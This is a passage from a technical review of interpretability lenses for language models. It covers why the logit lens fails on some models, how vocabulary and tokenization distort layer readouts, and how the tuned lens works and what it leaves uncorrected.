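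Pythia is the hardest family to classify. Its models pass Curth and colleagues' test, though with "non-monotonic patterns". In Billa's tests on 23 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the lens's best accuracy averaged only 5.5% for Pythia 160M and 11.8% for Pythia 6.9B. Belrose and colleagues tried using the lens on Pythia 12B to measure an example's difficulty by the number of layers before the top prediction stops changing. Examples that the model learned late in training should take more layers. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.62 on nine tasks but negative on two others, including −0.34 on a task about duplicate questions.

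| | Sensible tokens well before the last layer | Mostly noise or an input echo |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | GPT-2; Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B; Gemma 4 E4B; Qwen2.5 1.5B | GPT-Neo 2.7B; BLOOM 560M; OPT 125M |
| Untied | Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B; Llama 3.1 8B, 70B; Mistral 7B; Qwen2.5 7B; OLMo 2 1B | Pythia, on some tasks |

The logit lens fails on some tied models and works on some untied ones, so tying is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to be readable. Tying is a better predictor of the echo, which appears in GPT-2's raw embeddings, BLOOM and OPT, all of which are tied. GPT-Neo is also tied but shows no echo, because its token vectors share a large offset.

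The first column covers a wide range, from GPT-2, where the lens gives plausible guesses within a few layers, to most of the newer models, where it does so only in the last third or quarter of the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the lens's early readouts as untrustworthy in general. Most of the top tokens in early layers are outside the 1,000 most common ones, probably because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of less common tokens, so a random guess would usually be one of them.

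The three tied models that the logit lens fails to read also all date from 2021 and 2022 and use LayerNorm. More recent work has mostly repeated the finding that the lens fails on these models, without new measurements. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, from November 2026, still refers to the 2023 results for BLOOM and OPT.

### Other explanations for the failures

One possibility is that the later layers add roughly the same vector to the residual stream for every input. The logit lens decodes the stream as if the remaining layers added nothing. If they always lower the logits of rare tokens by 5, for example, the earlier layers can leave those logits 5 too high, but the lens will overstate the odds of a rare token against a common one by a factor of e⁵, about 148.

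Belrose and colleagues found a bias of this general kind in GPT-Neo 2.7B. They averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the final output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. It was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. So the lens favours certain tokens in GPT-Neo regardless of the text, as expected from a constant offset. The tuned lens, which learns a constant and a matrix for each layer, has much less bias. Because the constant and matrix were trained together, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the constant.

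A second candidate explanation is that a handful of entries in the residual stream vary far more than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel named these "rogue dimensions" in 2021. They can distort the lens's readout through the normalisation. For example, the vector (1, −1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1. Changing the last entry to 20 raises the root mean square to about 10, so RMSNorm shrinks the other three entries, and their effect on the logits, to about a tenth of their original size. If a later layer removes the large entry before the output, this distortion affects the lens's readout but not the model's own output.

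In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation from that layer on. Pythia's embeddings are untied, so tying isn't needed to produce these dimensions. Belrose and colleagues removed them when comparing the layers' statistics but don't report how removing them affects a logit-lens readout, which would be the direct test.

After removing those two dimensions, Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how much each entry of the hidden state varies and which entries vary together. The similarity falls steadily as the layers get further apart. The final layer often differs sharply from the ones before it, which matters because W_U is fitted to the final layer.

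They also checked whether this drift affects decoding. They trained a translator, the affine map that a tuned lens uses, for each layer of Pythia 12B and applied it to the other layers. The less similar two layers' covariances were, the worse the transferred translator performed (a rank correlation of −0.78). This supports drift as an explanation, but it is a correlation within one untied model, and it concerns translators, not the plain lens. Covariance can also miss a change of coordinates. If the vectors spread equally in every direction, rotating them all by 90 degrees leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, but W_U would then read the wrong directions.

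*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) attributes the unreadable middle layers to rotation. Decoding accuracy in those layers is about 5 to 8% with the plain lens and 30 to 36% with a single learned linear map. A linear map could undo a rotation, but it could also correct for stretched or mixed-up dimensions, so the improvement doesn't show that rotation is the cause.

The role of the last layer has been tested most directly. If the last layer does unusual computation that the lens skips, running it before decoding should fix the readout. The extended lens by nostalgebraist does this, but it only partly succeeds on GPT-Neo. On BLOOM 560M, Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with and without the last layer. The tuned lens was much better either way, so skipping the last layer can't be the whole problem.

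Final layers behave oddly in many models. Curth and colleagues found that the probability of family words dips in the final layers of almost all the models they tested. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the ten-step stories reaches 50% in the middle layers and drops to 10% at the end, where the top token is often a blank to fill in. These drops occur in models that are already readable before the final layers, so they can't explain why the earlier layers of other models are unreadable.

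Billa reports a more extreme effect that is probably an error. In some models, the lens's accuracy falls almost to zero at the last layer, where by definition it should equal the model's own. Billa attributes this to a normalisation mismatch and, for Gemma, to a different kind of representation. A simpler explanation would be that the code normalised the vector twice, since the Transformers library returns the last vector already normalised. When *JLence* decoded the raw final vector in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the result matched the model's logits exactly.

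Training can also change how early the logit lens can read a model, even when tying stays the same. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, training only on the answer word. When they updated all the weights, family words became decodable at much earlier layers, especially in the larger models. When they used LoRA, which here made small adjustments to the attention weights alone, that depth hardly changed. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability, and they may have computed the answer earlier rather than stored it differently. Still, the experiment supports their suggestion that differences in training keep the residual stream closer to the output vectors in some models than in others.

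Belrose and colleagues' results on Pythia 6.9B suggest why an untied model might be readable. At every layer, the update to the residual stream points slightly in the direction that reduces prediction error at least 95% of the time. Deleting any single layer other than the first barely affects perplexity. If most layers make small improvements to a running prediction, we would expect them to write it in a form that W_U can use, whether or not W_U is also the embedding matrix.

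Lopardo and colleagues compare the two OLMo 1B models, which is a more direct test of tying, although they use the tuned lens and only one training run of each model.

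## How does the vocabulary change what a readout shows?

GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B both have tied embeddings, but GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and Gemma's has about 256,000. This difference alone shifts several standard measurements by easily calculated amounts, even if the logit lens works equally well on both models. Readouts also depend on which words are single tokens, which vocabulary size doesn't reliably predict. Llama 3 has four times as many tokens as Llama 2, yet its output in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appears more fragmented under the lens.

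### Measurements that depend on the number of tokens

A lens with no information would give each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/|V|. Its KL divergence from the model's final distribution p would be

KL(p‖uniform) = Σ_i p_i log2(p_i |V|) = log2|V| − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of p, which measures in bits how uncertain the model's own prediction is. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, so an even guess can be at most log2|V| bits away. This uniform-guess ceiling is 15.6 bits for GPT-2 and 18.0 bits for Gemma 2. If the two models are equally certain, a layer with no readable information looks more than 2 bits worse in Gemma.

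A lens's KL divergence can exceed the log2|V| ceiling when the lens assigns high probability to the wrong token. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1 and the lens gives it 2⁻³⁰, the divergence is 30 bits. A high-probability input echo, like BLOOM's, is an error of this kind. Dividing KL divergence by log2|V| makes uninformative layers comparable across models, but the result can still exceed 1.

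The entropy of the lens's own distribution has the same problem. Wendler and colleagues measured 14 bits in Llama 2's early layers, which is close to the maximum for that model's vocabulary. In Gemma 2, 14 bits would correspond to an even spread over 2¹⁴ tokens, or 6% of the vocabulary, so the distribution would already be far from uniform.

Ranks are hard to compare between models with different vocabulary sizes. Rank 100 is in the top 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary and the top 0.04% of Gemma's. A token placed at random would have an average rank of about 25,000 in GPT-2 and 128,000 in Gemma.

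For probabilities, the simplest case is a target token whose rivals all have the same logit. If the target's logit is higher by Δ, its probability is

p = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + |V| − 1)

A token reaches a probability of one half when its lead Δ is ln(|V| − 1), which is 10.8 nats in GPT-2 and 12.5 in Gemma. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and each additional nat of lead multiplies the token's odds by e.) The difference is ln(256,000/50,257) = 1.63 nats, so a lead that gives a token 50% in GPT-2 gives it only 16% in Gemma.

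Real rivals have unequal logits, which usually makes the effect smaller. Many of Gemma's additional tokens belong to languages other than English. If the lens puts the logits of all 206,000 additional tokens 10 nats below those of the other rivals on an English prompt, together they take away about as much probability as nine ordinary rivals. The model learns to keep irrelevant tokens low at its last layer because the training loss penalises probability given to them. The loss doesn't directly penalise the logit lens's output at layer 5, so vocabulary size should matter most in the early layers.

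Vocabulary size probably doesn't explain why Gemma 2 becomes readable so much later than GPT-2. In the *JLence* test, "Paris" ranked around 5,000th at best in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. The same percentile in GPT-2's vocabulary would be about rank 1,000, which is still far from a readable prediction.

### More tokens than dimensions

Every logit in a readout comes from the same d numbers in the residual stream. A larger vocabulary adds more logits without adding information to the residual stream. The number of tokens per dimension, |V|/d, is about 65 in GPT-2 small, 111 in Gemma 2 2B and 31 in Llama 3 8B. At most d token vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so some of them must overlap.

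The ratio |V|/d also sets an exact minimum for the total overlap. If every output vector is scaled to length 1, a token's squared cosines with all the tokens in the vocabulary, including itself, add up to at least |V|/d on average. This follows from the |V| by |V| matrix of cosines. Its eigenvalues add up to |V|, because every diagonal entry is 1, and at most d of them are non-zero. The squared cosines add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal |V|/d. The minimum is therefore |V|²/d for the whole matrix, or |V|/d per token. Each token contributes 1 to its own sum, so in GPT-2 small, overlap with other tokens must contribute at least about 64 on average.

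A higher ratio doesn't mean that two typical tokens overlap more, though, because the total is spread over more pairs:

| Model | Tokens per dimension | Lowest possible typical cosine | Closest rival if directions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| BLOOM 560M | 245 | 0.031 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 111 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 0.015 | 0.07 |

"Typical" means the root mean square over all pairs. It is close to 1/√d when the vocabulary is much larger than the width d, so it depends almost entirely on the width. The last column estimates the largest cosine between one token and any other if all the directions were random. This estimate grows slowly with vocabulary size V, roughly as √(log V). By either measure, Gemma 2 2B has less unavoidable overlap than GPT-2 small, even though it has more tokens per dimension.

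Real token vectors overlap far more than they have to. Arora measured an average cosine of 0.225 in GPT-2 small, which is mostly due to an offset that the vectors share. Related words also tend to have similar vectors, so if the lens ranks ten European capitals highest, they may reflect one direction in the residual stream rather than ten separate candidates.

The same problem affects the Jacobian lens, which replaces the logit lens's token vectors with corrected ones for each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced that lens, notes that there are more token vectors than dimensions, so a residual-stream vector has no unique breakdown into tokens. The paper narrows the possibilities by allowing only a few tokens with non-negative weights, but it calls the number of tokens somewhat arbitrary.

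### Which words are single tokens

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a sample of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rarer words stay split into several. Most tokenizers also don't merge across spaces, so "New York" is at least two tokens however large the vocabulary is.

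Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, measured how often 14 existing tokenizers split a word into two or more tokens, using translations of the same sentences in five languages. Their figures for three of the tokenizers are:

| Share of words split | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23% | 20% | 11% |
| Italian | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| Chinese | 82% | 35% | 21% |
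| Farsi | 90% | 58% | 53% |
| Turkish | 76% | 72% | 69% |

The larger vocabularies split fewer words here, but this isn't always the case. BLOOM's tokenizer has about 250,000 tokens and splits 25% of English words, which is more than GPT-2's does. Phi-3's has only 32,064 tokens and splits 16%. A large vocabulary can include tokens for many languages, computer code or variants of common words, and only some of these help with any particular prompt.

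Examples from the same paper show how this would affect a readout. The Italian "d'Italia" means "of Italy" and "L'intento" means "the intent". The Turkish "saatteki" means "in the hour", and "saatdeki" is a misspelling of it.

| Text | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | Google + 's | Google + 's | Google + 's |
| d'Italia | d + ' + It + alia | d + 'It + alia | d + ' + Italia |
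| L'intento | L + ' + intent + o | L + 'int + ento | L + ' + int + ento |
| saatteki | sa + at + te + ki | sa + atte + ki | sa + atte + ki |
| saatdeki | sa + at + d + eki | sa + at + deki | saat + de + ki |

Suppose all three models are about to output "d'Italia" and represent the country equally well. A perfect lens on Gemma 2 could show "Italia". On GPT-2 it could show only "It", which looks like the English pronoun. In Llama 3.2 the token also includes the apostrophe, so the model has to predict it one position earlier, at the "d". Llama therefore has no separate apostrophe position, and a researcher could not compare all three models there.

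Gemma's larger vocabulary does not help with "L'intento". GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on English, so it keeps "intent" whole, while Gemma's produces the less informative "int". In the Turkish rows, Gemma has a token for "saat", the word for hour, but its tokenizer uses that token only in the misspelt form. Even a perfect prediction of the correct form would therefore begin with the token "sa".

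In other scripts, tokens can be smaller than a letter. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens in *The Latin Substrate* to study how models convert words between scripts. When Llama 2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the lens showed the Latin fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari characters appeared. They chose Llama 2 for this example because its tokenizer has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama 3's tokenizer splits them into byte-level pieces, which makes the lens output too fragmented to follow.

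They also measured how often this happens, mainly in newer models. A step counts if the lens's top token is a Latin-script fragment of the word and has a probability above 0.1. In the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a noticeable share of steps met this criterion for all five target scripts. Comparing these rates between models is less reliable, because the tokenizer determines how many steps a word takes. The 0.1 cut-off also gets stricter as the vocabulary grows. If all other tokens have equal logits, the top token needs a lead about 2.1 nats larger to reach the cut-off with Aya's 255,000-token vocabulary than with Llama 2's.

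### Scoring a word by its first token

Researchers often deal with split words by scoring only the first token. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gave 2,500 questions with one-word answers to Qwen2.5 7B and told the model not to use the answer. The paper tracked the forbidden word through the layers with the logit lens, using the first token of any word that had several.

Scoring a word by its first token can overstate the word's probability, because other words may begin with the same token. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) explains that a token's probability covers every text whose encoding starts with that token. If a model gives "Italia" a probability of 0.3 and other continuations beginning with the token "It" a total of 0.2, the first-token score is 0.5. A model that has "Italia" as a single token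 and makes the same prediction would get 0.3. The model that splits the word would therefore appear to predict it earlier and more confidently.

The first-token score can also miss probability because the same text can have several encodings. A model could produce "Italia" as "It" and "alia" even if its tokenizer has a token for the whole word. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) argues that it is therefore incorrect to count only the standard encoding, though in its GPT-2 example, "Hello, world", most of the probability was on that encoding. We would expect this of a final output, since the model learned from text in the standard encoding. A middle layer's readout isn't directly trained this way, so it might put less of its probability on the standard encoding.

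Rana's measure of the model's actual output avoids the overstatement. It multiplies the probabilities of all the word's tokens, then multiplies by the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". This is awkward to extend to the lens, because to get the probability of "alia", the researcher has to append "It" to the prompt and read the lens at the new position. The input then contains half the word, which makes the rest much easier to predict. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that the layer held "Italia" one position earlier.

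### Several tokens for the same word

Some words have the opposite problem and appear in the vocabulary several times. Gemma 2 has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello", and more for the same forms with a leading space. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that such duplicates reduce the effective size of the vocabulary. Duplicates can also hide a correct prediction. If a lens gives four forms of "Paris" 0.15 each and "the" 0.2, "the" is the top token even though "Paris" has 0.6 in total. Splitting a word's probability evenly between four tokens lowers each one's logit by ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, relative to the logits of other words.

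At the output, the context usually determines which spelling the model predicts, because a word in the middle of an English sentence needs a space before it. A middle layer might represent the city before the model has selected a spelling. The duplicates would then lower the lens's accuracy most in the layers where researchers look for the first sign of an answer.

Rana's output measure accounts for this too. It sums over the word as given, in lower case, capitalised and in upper case, each with and without a leading space, which makes six forms for most words. The lens analysis tracks a single token, so its values are not directly comparable with those of the output measure, even at the last layer.

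### Common, rare and under-trained tokens

The output matrix also contains information about how common each token is. At a single position x, the log-probability of token w is h_x · u_w − ln Z_x, where h_x is the normalised final vector, u_w is the token's column of W_U, and Z_x is the sum in the softmax. Averaging over many positions gives approximately

ln(average probability of w) ≈ h̄ · u_w − B

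where h̄ is the average final vector and B is the same for every token. The approximation lies in treating the average of the logarithms as the logarithm of the average. The formula implies that the model's average probability for a token depends on how far the token's output vector extends along one shared direction, h̄.

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, tested this with a linear regression that predicts each token's average log-probability from its output vector. The regression explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, 86% in Pythia 2.8B and 88% in GPT-J 6B, compared with 0.1% or less for random vectors. GPT-2's embeddings are tied and those of the other two families are not, so output vectors can encode token probability without tying. In the untied models, the input vectors also predicted the output probabilities,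 but explained less of the variance, 81% for Pythia and 66% for GPT-J.

Cho and colleagues then changed individual output vectors along the direction the regression found. This raised or lowered a token's average probability by up to a factor of 20, fairly accurately and with little effect on other tokens. In Pythia checkpoints, the output matrix encodes token frequency very early in training, before most of the weights have changed much.

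This matters for the lens because a middle layer has its own average vector. If that vector extends less far along h̄ than the final one, the lens gives common tokens too little probability and rare ones too much, whatever the text. A model with a large vocabulary has more rare tokens whose probability the lens can overstate. Cho and colleagues' derivation doesn't need the LayerNorm bias β, which RMSNorm lacks, so the lens could be biased towards common words in models with RMSNorm much as it is in GPT-2, although all four models in the regression use LayerNorm.

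The rarest tokens hardly appear in the model's training data. They arise when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text, which is a particular risk when developers reuse an existing tokenizer. *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) describes broad agreement that the two should be trained on the same kind of data, and criticizes developers for rarely explaining why they reuse one. The best-known such token is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which can make a model behave strangely when it appears in a prompt.

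*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives methods for finding these tokens automatically, and the choice of method depends on whether the model is tied. In an untied model, if a token never appears in the training text, its input vector keeps its random starting value, except that weight decay steadily shrinks it. An unusually short input vector is therefore a warning sign. In a tied model, the input vector is also the output vector, so it is updated at every position. Land and Bartolo therefore look for output vectors that resemble those of tokens known to be unused.

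Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found that the two matrices differ for common tokens as well as rare ones. During training of Pythia 160M, the output vectors moved about 3.2 times as far as the input vectors, and this held in each tenth of the vocabulary when sorted by frequency.

Unused tokens could also clutter a lens readout. If a token is never the right answer, training only pushes its output vector away from the final residual-stream vectors, so that vector ends up pointing roughly opposite to h̄. This keeps the token's logit low at the last layer. But if the average vector at an early layer points in a different direction from h̄, the lens may rank unused tokens near the top. Strange tokens in an early readout therefore may not reflect anything the model is computing. Land and Bartolo searched the weights and tested suspicious tokens in prompts, not in lens readouts,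 so their results don't show how often this happens.

### Making readouts comparable

The most direct remedy is to compare only words that are single tokens in every model. Let C be a list of such words. The lens's probability for word w within the list is

p_C(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_{c∈C} exp(z_c)

If a readout compares only the n words on a list, it ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and random guessing is right one time in n. With two words, the result depends only on their logit difference.

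The drawback is that some word on the list always ranks first, however unlikely the listed words are. "Paris" could beat "London" while both are around 100,000th place in the full vocabulary, and an input echo would go unnoticed. Reporting the list's combined probability, as Curth and colleagues did for their family words, would reveal this, but that total again depends on the full vocabulary. The list will also consist mainly of short, common English words, which may be the words the lens reads best.

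Adding up the probabilities of a word's forms solves the problem of duplicates but favors models with more forms. If every token were equally likely, a word with six forms in the vocabulary would get six times the probability of a word with one. Gurgurov and colleagues summed over whole scripts to find the attention heads that determine which script a model writes in. They summed exp(z) over all tokens that begin with a character of one script, did the same for Latin script, and took the difference of the logarithms. If all logits were equal, a script with 100 times as many tokens as another would score 4.6 nats higher. However, they measured how much the difference changed when they replaced a head's output, so any constant offset cancelled out.

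Percentile rank corrects for the number of tokens, but the correction is fair only if the additional tokens are plausible predictions. If 200,000 of Gemma's tokens are irrelevant to an English prompt and the lens ranks them all last, their presence puts a mediocre guess at rank 5,000 in the top 2%. In that case raw rank would be the fairer comparison with GPT-2, and reporting both takes little extra work.

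Bits per byte is the standard way to compare the predictions of models with different tokenizers. It is the sum of −log2 of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, divided by the number of bytes in the text rather than tokens. (Altıntaş and colleagues use the name for the loss divided by log2|V|.) The text "d'Italia" has 8 bytes. If each of GPT-2's four tokens contributes 3 bits and each of Gemma's three contributes 4, both models total 12 bits, or 1.5 bits per byte. A lens can be measured the same way, by summing its KL divergence from the model's final distribution over every position and dividing by the number of bytes.

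An even guess over the vocabulary has a higher loss per token in Gemma than in GPT-2, but Gemma needs fewer tokens for the same text. Altıntaş and colleagues found that an English word takes 1.30 tokens on average with GPT-2's tokenizer and 1.14 with Gemma 2's, so the loss per English word is practically the same, about 20.3 bits in GPT-2 and 20.5 in Gemma. In their training data for the 14 models, which mixes five languages, a GPT-2 token covers 2.6 bytes on average and a Gemma token 4.7. On that data, an even guess has a loss of 5.9 bits per byte with GPT-2's tokenizer and only 3.8 with Gemma's. Gemma now looks better than GPT-2, so a fair comparison also has to use text that both tokenizers handle well.

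Bits per byte is also an average over a whole text, including the easily predicted second halves of split words. It works for comparing layers or lenses overall, but it can't show whether a particular layer contains "Paris".

The cleanest way to remove these effects is to compare models that share a tokenizer. OPT uses GPT-2's, as Altıntaş and colleagues note, so the vocabulary can't explain why the lens keeps returning the input token in OPT 125M but not in GPT-2. Pythia's vocabulary is almost the same size as GPT-2's, but it comes from the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer, so comparing Pythia with GPT-2 controls for vocabulary size but not for which tokens the vocabulary contains.

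No study seems to vary vocabulary size alone and measure how well a lens works, but suitable models exist. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights but different tokenizers, with vocabularies from 259 to about 256,000 tokens. Tokens shared between vocabularies also started with identical vectors. But vocabulary size and composition vary together in these models. All 14 are also untied, so they can't be used to study how vocabulary interacts with tying.

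*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) separates the two better. They trained models in five languages with eight vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 114,688 tokens, and kept the tokenizer's training method and the other model settings fixed within each series. Composition still can't stay completely constant, because a larger vocabulary has to contain more rare words. A larger vocabulary also adds parameters to the model.

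They tested their models on benchmarks and didn't apply a lens, but they released the weights. The uniform-guess ceiling would rise from 13.0 to 16.8 bits across the series, so a study of lens quality would have to allow for up to 3.8 bits of difference in the early layers before attributing any of it to how the models compute.

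## What do the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens correct?

The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens replace that assumption with an estimate of what those layers do. Both multiply the residual stream by a layer-specific d-by-d matrix before applying the model's own unembedding, W_U.

Both lenses can correct for a difference between a layer's coordinates and those of the last layer, whether or not the model ties its embeddings. The tuned lens also removes part of the effect of vocabulary size. Neither lens changes which words are single tokens. On open models, the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens varies widely, and embedding tying doesn't predict how large it is.

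### How the tuned lens works

Each layer k adds an output F_k to the residual stream, so the final vector is

h_L = h_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L

The logit lens sets all of these later outputs to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later outputs have a large average, W_U fits vectors that include this average, and the lens gives it vectors that don't. Their first change is to add a constant vector b_l, learned separately for each layer:

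softmax(norm(h_l + b_l) W_U)

Adding a constant can correct an error that is the same for every input. GPT-Neo's raw embeddings share an offset m, which makes the readout return the same token every time. If we ignore the normalisation, adding −m would cancel this offset. But the readout would then return the input token, as GPT-2's does, because the rest of each embedding still matches its own token best.

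Their second change is a matrix A_l, which can rotate, stretch or mix the entries of the residual stream:

tuned lens at layer l = softmax(norm(h_l A_l + b_l) W_U)

A_l and b_l together form the layer's translator. In a tied model, A_l can also break the symmetry between input and output tokens, so the translator can give "York" a high score after "New" without giving "New" a high score after "York". In effect, each layer gets its own output matrix, A_l W_U, which no longer matches the embedding table.

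Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's, averaged over a large sample of text. The model's own weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues used the model's prediction as the target, rather than the actual next token, so that training would not reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. Billa's trained decoder illustrates this risk, since it scored higher than Gemma itself on geography.

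Each translator starts as the identity. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in total, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

### Why Belrose and colleagues wanted a new lens

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" criticizes the logit lens partly for its bias towards certain tokens, which the paper measures in GPT-Neo 2.7B. Suppose the lens underrates commas at layer 10 in every text. Anyone who knows this can predict, before seeing the text, that later layers will raise the comma's probability. A rational belief shouldn't move in a direction known in advance, so the paper argues that we can't interpret such a series of readouts as a belief changing in response to evidence.

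"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also cites rogue dimensions and representational drift in Pythia 12B as reasons for the tuned lens. The lens adds a constant to correct the average error and uses a matrix that is meant to correct drift.

None of this has much to do with untied embeddings. The paper shows the logit lens failing on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, which all have tied embeddings. Pythia's embeddings are untied, but the derivation of the tuned lens doesn't involve W_E, and the argument about average outputs applies to any model with a residual stream.

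### Why it keeps the unembedding

A researcher could instead train a new output matrix for each layer, as earlier work did for image classifiers. Each matrix would need |V| × d parameters, which is |V|/d times as many as a translator's d × d matrix.

| Model | One translator matrix | One new output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.6 million | 39 million |
| BLOOM 560M | 1.0 million | 257 million |
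| Gemma 2 2B | 5.3 million | 590 million |

New output matrices for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would have about 15 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the model itself. The translator matrices would have 138 million. Belrose and colleagues also found that new output matrices needed more training steps and larger batches, and often ended up with worse perplexity.

### How well the tuned lens performs

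The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested. In Pythia and the related GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity also varied less between separately trained models. Some of the differences between these models under the logit lens must therefore come from the readout. Neither tying nor the tokenizer can be the cause, because the Pythia models are all untied and share a tokenizer.

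Perplexities are harder to compare across model families because the lenses for GPT-Neo ran the model's last layer before decoding, while those for GPT-2, OPT and Pythia skipped it. Belrose and colleagues also trained the lenses on different text, using held-out text from each model's own training data where they could. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, they had to use the Pile, which Pythia was trained on.

A translator trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss was greater when a translator was moved from a layer with rogue dimensions to one without them than in the reverse direction. Translators also transfer to fine-tuned models. A set trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a set trained on Vicuna. The largest increase in KL divergence was 0.3 bits per byte on general web text, and there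 was no significant difference on chat data.

Low perplexity doesn't show that a lens reads the same information that the model uses. To test whether the tuned lens does, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect its output. They measured a direction's effect by replacing the stream's component along it with the average value and recording how far the lens's output moved. After finding the direction with the largest effect, they repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found. They then removed each direction from the model itself.

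At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

They also checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text and compared the resulting shifts in probability. The shifts agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Both tests used untied models, so they don't show whether a translator relies on the right directions in a tied model.

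On the untied Pythia 12B, the logit lens gave a negative correlation between layer depth and learning difficulty on two of eleven tasks. The tuned lens gave positive correlations on all eleven and raised the one for duplicate questions from −0.34 to 0.59, though the logit lens still did better on three tasks. On the tied BLOOM 560M and GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens reproduced an earlier finding that when prompts contain deliberately wrong examples, accuracy peaks at an early layer and falls to chance by the last. The logit lens works too poorly on these models to show this pattern.

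### What the tuned lens leaves in place

Training changes what an uninformative layer looks like, and this removes part of the effect of vocabulary size. Suppose a layer holds nothing useful, so the best its lens can do is give the same distribution q every time. The q that minimises the average KL divergence is the model's average prediction, p̄, and the divergence that remains is

H(p̄) − average of H(p)

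For an even guess over the vocabulary, the first term would be log2|V|. If the model uses three tokens of a four-token vocabulary with average probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, H(p̄) is 1.5 bits and log2|V| is 2. Adding four tokens that the model never predicts raises log2|V| to 3 but leaves H(p̄) at 1.5. The tuned lens can come close to the lower ceiling, H(p̄), because Cho and colleagues showed that the output vectors encode average token probability almost linearly. A constant vector can therefore make common tokens more probable and rare ones less probable.

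A low KL divergence in an early layer is then weak evidence that the layer contains a prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, examined tuned lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the matrix was effectively the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector, which is the same for every input. Without that vector, the two readouts were almost the same. The original tuned lens recipe starts each matrix at the identity, so if Gurnee and colleagues used it, the matrices may have stayed there because changing them would have done little to reduce the training loss.

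The translator can't change the tokenizer, so even the best possible tuned lens shows only the first token of a split word. The translator also can't change the geometry of the output vectors. The logit difference between tokens i and j is x · (u_i − u_j), where x is the translator's normalised output and u_i and u_j are the tokens' columns of W_U. If the two columns are nearly identical, the logits are too, unless x has a very large component along u_i − u_j.

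A linear map also can't reproduce a nonlinear computation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of an attention head whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. Such a head gets a low score with or without the tuned lens.

The training target creates a different problem. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can learn to use anything in the current vector that correlates with that output. Suppose a later attention head will fetch the word "red" from earlier in the text. The current vector may contain a direction that is usually present when the model outputs "red" but has no effect on that output. The tuned lens can still learn to decode this direction as "red".

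Gurnee and colleagues found a tendency of this kind in Sonnet 4.5. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward, with "Mars" ranked lower in some readouts. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments before 58%.

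### The Jacobian lens

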